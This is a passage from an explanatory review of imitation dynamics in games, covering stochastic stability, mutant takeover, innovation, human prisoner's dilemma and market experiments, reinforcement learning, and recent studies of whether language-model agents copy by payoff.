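(The 2010 paper counts the errors needed to leave the highest effort as the largest number of neighbourhoods that don't overlap, which can be too low. In a ring of seven agents, only two neighbourhoods of three fit without overlapping, but two slips always leave at least one neighbourhood untouched. Leaving either the lowest or the highest effort takes three errors, so both are stochastically stable, although the paper's theorem predicts only the lowest. Its prediction of the highest effort is still correct whenever the number of non-overlapping neighbourhoods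 exceeds the size of the smallest one.)

The objection about waiting times is weaker here. When agents see only their neighbours, the expected wait for the lowest effort grows like 1/ε as errors become rarer. When they see further and the highest effort prevails, the wait grows like 1/ε raised to the size of the smallest neighbourhood. Neither exponent depends on population size. Still, if the smallest neighbourhood has three members and ε is 1%, the wait is on the order of a hundred rounds for the lowest effort and a million for the highest. A firm can therefore fall into low effort much faster than it can recover.

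The network matters more in two-strategy coordination games. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer had earlier studied highest-earner imitators on a ring who see only the agents they play with. If each agent plays only its two nearest neighbours, the risk-dominant strategy wins. With larger neighbourhoods, the payoff-dominant strategy can win, because agents at the edge of a group using it can see the high earners further inside.

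### When a single mutant can take over

Counting the errors needed to leave each consensus doesn't help predict which one is reached if a single error can be enough to leave any of them. This can happen when agents sometimes copy lower earners, as under the Fermi rule. A lone user of a new strategy, called a mutant, then has some chance of spreading it to everyone, even if the mutant earns less at first.

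Fudenberg and Imhof showed that the long-run distribution then depends on these chances. If errors are rare enough, the population almost always returns to a consensus before the next error. One can therefore ignore the mixed states and treat the population as jumping between consensus states. It jumps from consensus on i to consensus on j at a rate proportional to

$$\mu_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the relative rate at which i-users switch to j by mistake, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the chance that a single j-user takes over a population of i-users.

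With two strategies and equal error rates, the share of time at consensus on A is

$$\frac{\rho_{BA}}{\rho_{AB}+\rho_{BA}}.$$

For example, if a lone A-user takes over one time in 50 and a lone B-user one time in 200, the population spends 80% of its time at A and 20% at B. This split depends only on the ratio of the two chances, even if both are small.

Fudenberg and Imhof also give an example with three strategies, using the Moran process described earlier. The payoffs are:

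| | Opponent uses 1 | Opponent uses 2 | Opponent uses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent uses 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Agent uses 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Each consensus is a Nash equilibrium, and consensus on strategy 3 pays the most. The shares of time at each consensus depend on the size of the population and on who makes mistakes:

| Agents | Error rates | Time at 1 | Time at 2 | Time at 3 |
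|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| 50 | Equal | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| 10 | Users of 2 err a hundredth as often | 10% | 87% | 3% |
| 50 | Users of 2 err a hundredth as often | 8% | 0.4% | 91% |

When error rates are equal, the smaller population, of ten agents, spends most of its time at the worst consensus. A constant ratio between error rates also matters in this population, although it doesn't change which consensus is favoured when one counts errors. When users of strategy 2 make fewer errors, that strategy's share of the time rises from 6% to 87%, because they rarely leave it by mistake.

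The method doesn't apply to the earlier coordination game with highest-earner imitation, where a lone mutant never takes over. It also requires the time between errors to be long compared with the time a takeover takes. This is a severe restriction in anticoordination games, where a mixture of strategies can last for an exponentially long time. Unless errors are exponentially rare too, new mutants arrive long before the population reaches consensus, and the population spends most of its time near the mixture.

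### Trying new strategies on purpose

People may also try a new strategy because they expect a higher payoff. *Imitation and the Emergence of Nash Equilibrium Play* (Cartwright, 2003) models players who sometimes copy the highest earner they observe and sometimes innovate, which means switching to a strategy that would raise their own payoff by more than a small margin if nobody else changed strategy.

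The population can stop changing only if no agent wants to imitate or innovate. In the earlier market with identical costs, this rules out the competitive output of 6 each, because either firm could raise its profit from 0 to 9 by producing 3 instead. Both firms would keep their outputs only at the Cournot–Nash level of 4 each.

Cartwright proved that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than the small margin, under these conditions:

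- The population is large, and no small group has much effect on anyone else's payoff.
- Players form separate groups of limited size, and each player observes everyone in its own group and nobody else.
- Members of a group are similar, so a strategy that pays well for one also pays well for the others.
- When enough players change strategy and all of them gain, the total payoff of the population rises. Cartwright calls this a coordination game, which is a broader use of the term than the earlier one.

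The proof follows one possible sequence of events. Imitation first brings each group to a single strategy. If a player can still gain by innovating, it does so and becomes the highest earner in its group. The others copy it and also gain, because they are similar to it. The total payoff rises each time, so this cannot continue forever. Since this sequence always has some chance of occurring, the population eventually settles.

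Imitation and innovation can each make up for the other's weakness. Innovation brings back useful strategies that nobody is using, and imitation coordinates the players' choices. *Learning to play approximate Nash equilibria in games with many players* (Cartwright, 2003), an earlier version of the work, describes a game in which play is sure to settle when the two rules are combined, but not under either rule alone.

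If there are several equilibria, the theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach. Unlike random errors, innovation stops once nobody can gain enough from it, so the population stays at the first such equilibrium it reaches.

Its conditions on who observes whom are also hard to meet, because real social groups usually overlap. The first step of the proof requires some chance that all members of a group revise at once. Cartwright suggests that the results also hold when players take turns, but this is not true of his separate theorem on imitation alone. The earlier triangle of agents who earn more by differing meets that theorem's conditions but never settles when the agents revise one at a time.

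## Do people and artificial agents imitate as the models assume?

People sometimes copy higher earners, but less reliably than most of the models assume. The clearest evidence of copying comes from market experiments in which players don't know what determines their payoffs. In prisoner's dilemmas on networks, people's choices depend more on whether they and their neighbours just cooperated than on what their neighbours earned. People also often switch actions in ways that no pure copying rule allows. There is little evidence about artificial agents, because researchers have mostly made them copy instead of testing whether they do so on their own.

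### Three large experiments

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students at three German universities into 25 groups of 16. Each player had a site on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges and chose one action per round to play against all four neighbours. In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, they moved to random sites after every round.

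The other two experiments used larger networks. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 volunteers in Madrid on one lattice, in a setup close to Nowak and May's simulations. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran an experiment from Zaragoza with 1,229 people. Of these, 625 played on a lattice and 604 on a network in which some players had many more neighbours than others. In both experiments, the same people also played a version in which their neighbours changed every round.

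| | Germany | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per player | 4 | 8 | 4 on the lattice, 2 to 16 on the other network |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 25 | 47, later another 58 | 51 |
| R, S, T, P | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 7, 0, 10, 0 | 7, 0, 10, 0 |
| Cooperation at the start | 70% | Above 50% | About 60% |
| Cooperation at the end | About 15% | About 20% | About 30% |

After each round, players in all three experiments saw what each neighbour had done and earned. This let them copy the highest earner, but nobody told them to.

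Fixed neighbours made no lasting difference to cooperation in any of the experiments, though they should have if people had copied the highest earner. When the Madrid researchers simulated that rule with their own lattice and payoffs, cooperation either died out or spread to almost everyone, depending on the starting state, and never settled near the 20% they saw among people.

### Do people copy the highest earner?

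In the German experiment, 62% of the early choices matched the action of the highest earner in the player's neighbourhood, and the share rose over time. But players had only two actions, so many matches are coincidences. If a player who chooses at random goes against the top earner half the time, random choices would make up 76% of the total, twice the 38% that didn't match, and only 24% would be deliberate copying.

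The Madrid researchers tested whether their players' apparent imitation could be coincidence. More than 70% of the players' choices matched the top earner's last action. The researchers then shuffled the players' positions on the lattice a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of moves, so that players could not have been reacting to their new "neighbours". The shuffled data contained about as many matches as the real data. In questionnaires after the experiment, no player claimed to have copied the best-paid neighbour.

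Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same test to the German data. The top earner was almost always a defector, so almost anyone who defected seemed to be copying. About 75% of choices matched the top earner's, slightly more than in the shuffled data. The difference was statistically significant, so some players may have copied.

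Even if they did, they didn't do so every time, and highest-earner imitation requires that they do. This undermines the proof that networks of opponent-coordinating agents settle, because the sorted list of earnings is sure to rise only if each switching agent copies the highest earner it can see. It also undermines the theory of walls and fluctuation intervals, which assumes that every revising agent adopts the leading strategy.

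People might instead follow a probabilistic rule. Traulsen and colleagues found that players were more likely to switch when the best-paid neighbour using the other action was further ahead. They fitted the Fermi rule with payoffs in euros and estimated β at 1.2, which implies a 77% chance of switching if that neighbour earned €1 more than the player and a 23% chance if they earned €1 less. This rule fits the assumptions of the earlier results on probabilistic copying much better. But players who never look at earnings can produce the same pattern.

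### How often do people switch at random?

A player whose neighbours all use the player's own action has no other action to copy. Traulsen and colleagues found that people in this position often switched anyway. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time. The first figure is less certain because it comes from 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for the second.

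Some players may have switched strategically. A cooperator among cooperators can earn the most by defecting, and a defector among defectors may switch in the hope of restarting cooperation. Both switches bring back an action that nobody nearby is using, which pure imitation can't do.

This undermines every result in which the population stops at a consensus or an imitation equilibrium, because such players do not stay at either. That includes the theorem that well-mixed populations of coordination and prisoner's dilemma players always settle. The exponentially long waits for consensus also become meaningless, since the population would soon leave any consensus it reached.

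Errors this common also fit poorly with the theory of stochastic stability, which assumes that mistakes are very rare. When agents chose wrongly 1% of the time, the earlier group of ten spent about 9.5 billion times as long at consensus on B as at consensus on A. At an error rate of 25%, the ratio is only 243. The group would agree on B about 6% of the time, and on average two or three of the ten agents would be using A.

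People may explore less as they gain experience. In the German experiment, the share of choices that didn't match the top earner fell by about 4% of its value each round, from 38% at the start to about 15% by round 25. At that rate, it would take about 95 rounds to reach 1%. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, therefore concludes only that exploration prevents cooperation over the time spans that experiments can cover. In Madrid, however, cooperation was still around 20% after more than 100 rounds, when the same people were playing their third game.

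### Do people respond to earnings or to cooperation?

The Madrid researchers found that a player's next move depended on the player's own last move and on how many neighbours had cooperated. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had also cooperated. People who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when their neighbours had, and if anything slightly less likely. The researchers called this moody conditional cooperation. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled players' positions, but the matches with the top earner did not.

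Not everyone behaved this way. In the first Madrid game, the researchers classified 125 of the 169 players as conditional cooperators, 41 as always or mostly defecting, and three as always or mostly cooperating. By the last game, there were 91 conditional cooperators and 69 defectors.

In Zaragoza, players' moves again depended on their own last move and on their neighbours' cooperation. The largest payoff difference players saw in their neighbourhood did not predict whether they cooperated.

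Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, used these findings to reinterpret the Fermi curve in the German data. In that experiment, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earned €0.90, while one with a single cooperating neighbour earned €0.30. The second player would usually see a larger gap between their own earnings and a defector's. A player who stops cooperating because few neighbours cooperate will therefore seem to be reacting to the earnings gap.

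To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared players with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Within each group, the payoff gap no longer made a difference. Simulated conditional cooperators that ignored earnings also produced a Fermi-like curve, but agents that followed the Fermi rule did not produce moody conditional cooperation.

If people respond to cooperation and not to earnings, the results that depend on who earns most don't apply to them, including the spread of clusters on lattices and the influence of well-connected leaders. A theoretical paper, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), used the rule observed in Madrid to predict that cooperation would be the same on very different networks. As predicted, cooperation in Zaragoza changed over time in nearly the same way on the lattice and on the uneven network.

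The Zaragoza experiment didn't fully test the influence of well-connected players, because participants saw their neighbours' payoffs adjusted for the number of links. This adjustment removed the advantage that well-connected players have in the models.

### What happens when players can't see earnings?

A more direct test is to hide neighbours' earnings from some players. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, did this with 144 people in Brussels, who played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on 4 × 4 lattices. The payoffs were R = 5, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1. Everyone saw what their neighbours did, but only 80 also saw what their neighbours earned.

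Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both conditions. The conditions differed more in who switched. In a regression by Grujić and Lenaerts, the probability of switching rose with a neighbour's lead over the player:

| Neighbour's lead | Players who couldn't see earnings | Players who could |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points | 35% | 44% |

Seeing the lead therefore made players more likely to switch, as imitation predicts. But larger leads also went with more switching among players who couldn't see them. On the regression's scale, this association is about 40% as large as the one among players who saw earnings. It can't come from payoff-based copying, and it supports the argument that reactions to neighbours' actions can look like reactions to their earnings.

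Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people imitate more successful neighbours, but note that a large payoff gap might instead provoke an emotional response. Their statistics treat each decision as independent, although the players belonged to only nine groups and influenced one another within them, so the very small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, an earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no difference between players who saw each neighbour's payoff and players who saw only the average payoffs for cooperators and defectors. But both sets of players could still compare the payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

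The Brussels data also show why the shape of the network may hardly matter. In another regression, a player without payoff information cooperated with a probability of 0.215, plus 0.352 if the player had just cooperated, plus 0.027 for each neighbour who had. If a share $c_t$ of players cooperate in one round and everyone has four neighbours, the expected share in the next round is

$$c_{t+1} = 0.215 + 0.352\,c_t + 0.027 \times 4c_t.$$

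This formula holds on any network in which everyone has four neighbours, because each cooperator raises the probability for four other players. The share of cooperators moves quickly towards 40%, the value that the formula leaves unchanged. For players who saw earnings, the same calculation gives 33%. Individuals keep switching while the overall share stays roughly constant, so the population neither reaches consensus nor freezes.

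The formula is only an approximation, because it gives neighbours the same influence whether or not the player has just cooperated. The experiments found that players respond differently in these two cases, so the positions of cooperators could matter a little.

### Whom do people copy in markets?

People seem to copy more when they can't work out which action pays best. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005) reports a market experiment in which 162 people played for 60 rounds in changing groups of three. Each player chose one of five actions. The players knew that their payoff depended on all three players' choices, but they didn't know how.

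The actions represented outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40 units. The price was 120 minus total output, and there were no costs. Each of the three firms earned 900 if all chose 30, the Cournot–Nash output, and nothing if all chose 40, the competitive output.

Each player had a fixed role, X, Y or Z, and every group contained one player in each role. Some players saw the actions and profits of their direct competitors, some saw those of players with the same role in other groups, and some saw both. In theory, this difference in information determines where imitators end up:

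- **Imitators who see competitors** should move to the competitive output, as in Vega-Redondo's theorem.
- **Imitators who see the same role elsewhere** should move to the Cournot–Nash output. A firm that leaves this output earns less than its counterparts in other groups, so they don't copy it.

The researchers also simulated players who copied the highest earner 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Average profits over the last 30 rounds were:

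| Whom players saw | Simulated imitators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Direct competitors | 205 | 605 |
| Both | 591 | 691 |
| Same role in other groups | 855 | 805 |

People's profits came in the predicted order, and the differences were statistically significant. But those who saw their competitors earned far more than both the simulated imitators and the zero profit predicted when errors are very rare. Imitation therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

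The individual choices also show some imitation. About 58% of them were consistent with highest-earner imitation, counting players who kept their action when another had done better. Random choices with the same overall frequencies would have been consistent 35% of the time. Players switched to an action that had done worse than their own in 8% of choices, compared with 16% for random play. About one player in ten followed the rule in more than 80% of decisions. Players were more likely to copy the further the best observed payoff was above their own, as Schlag's rule predicts.

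Players often tried actions they hadn't just seen anyone use. Such actions made up 33% of choices among players who saw their competitors, 42% among those who saw players in the same role elsewhere, and 27% among those who saw both. A model of these players must therefore include innovation as well as imitation.

The difference between markets and prisoner's dilemmas makes sense given Schlag's original problem, in which people choose between actions of unknown value. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, players knew the payoffs and could work out that defecting paid at least as much as cooperating, so they had little to learn from a neighbour's earnings. Many of the rock-paper-scissors players also had little to learn this way, and they too showed little sign of copying.

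These experiments also leave out the games that most of the convergence theorems cover. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues noted in 2014 that little was known experimentally about coordination and anticoordination games on networks. In a prisoner's dilemma, the top earner is usually a defector, so copying the top earner and pursuing one's own interest lead to the same choice. Anticoordination games would distinguish these two motives, because the action that just earned the most may be the wrong one to copy.

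### Learning without watching anyone

A population can follow the replicator equation without its members imitating each other. Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that an agent that learns only from its own payoffs can follow the same equation on average.

Suppose an agent uses A with probability p, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it has just used, by more if the payoff was higher. If θ is a small step size, the update is

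$$p \;\to\; \begin{cases} p + \theta u_A(1-p) & \text{after using A,}\\ p - \theta u_B\,p & \text{after using B.} \end{cases}$$

The agent uses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the average change is

$$p\,\theta u_A(1-p) - (1-p)\,\theta u_B\,p = \theta\,p(1-p)(u_A-u_B).$$

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, multiplied by the step size. For example, let p = 0.5, θ = 0.1, $u_A$ = 0.8 and $u_B$ = 0.4. After using A, the agent raises p to 0.54, and after using B, it lowers p to 0.48. The average is 0.51, although the agent never observes anyone else's payoff.

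*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (2020) explains that the probability p here corresponds to a strategy's share in a population. One learner corresponds to a whole population, so two learners playing each other correspond to two populations, like the citizens and inspectors in the inspection game. The mathematics is more complicated for many learners who each have their own probabilities, and Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, found that the replicator equation is then only a special case.

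The match also holds only for small steps over a limited time. With a fixed step size, a learner can get stuck on the worse action by chance. Every positive payoff from B makes B more likely, so there is some chance that the learner will use B in every later round. The equation, by contrast, always leads to A if A always has the higher payoff and p starts above zero.

Therefore, neither a smooth approach to equilibrium nor a cycle that fits the replicator equation is evidence of imitation. To detect copying, researchers have to change what agents can see about each other, as the Brussels and market experiments did.

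### Do language-model agents copy by payoff?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison with agents based on large language models. Several studies from those years apply imitation dynamics to such agents, but the researchers or their software do the copying.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents play social dilemmas in groups of 4 or 64. The simulation then makes less successful users copy the model and general attitude chosen by more successful ones. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with equal shares of three types of agent and uses the replicator equation to work out which will spread. One type comes to dominate in one of the games, but no agent decides to copy another.

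*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) does the same for three personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the measured payoff matrix, one persona earns the most against every opponent, so the equation leads to consensus on it. Its smallest lead is only 2.34 to 2.33 per round, so its advantage is somewhat uncertain.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) provides indirect evidence against payoff-based copying. Under the Fermi rule, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as making agents ten times as sensitive to payoff gaps. Larger payoffs therefore led to more defection in the study's imitation model, but the language-model agents cooperated more when payoffs were larger. This evidence is indirect because the model describes a population whose members change their rules, while the language-model agents stayed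 the same.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) has the design closest to the human experiments and uses the payoffs of the Zaragoza experiment. Each agent has instructions to maximise its own earnings and sees its neighbours' payoffs, adjusted for the number of links. Some agents choose at random throughout. The others have the information they need to copy by payoff. Researchers could test whether they use it by hiding the payoffs from some of them, as Grujić and Lenaerts did with people.
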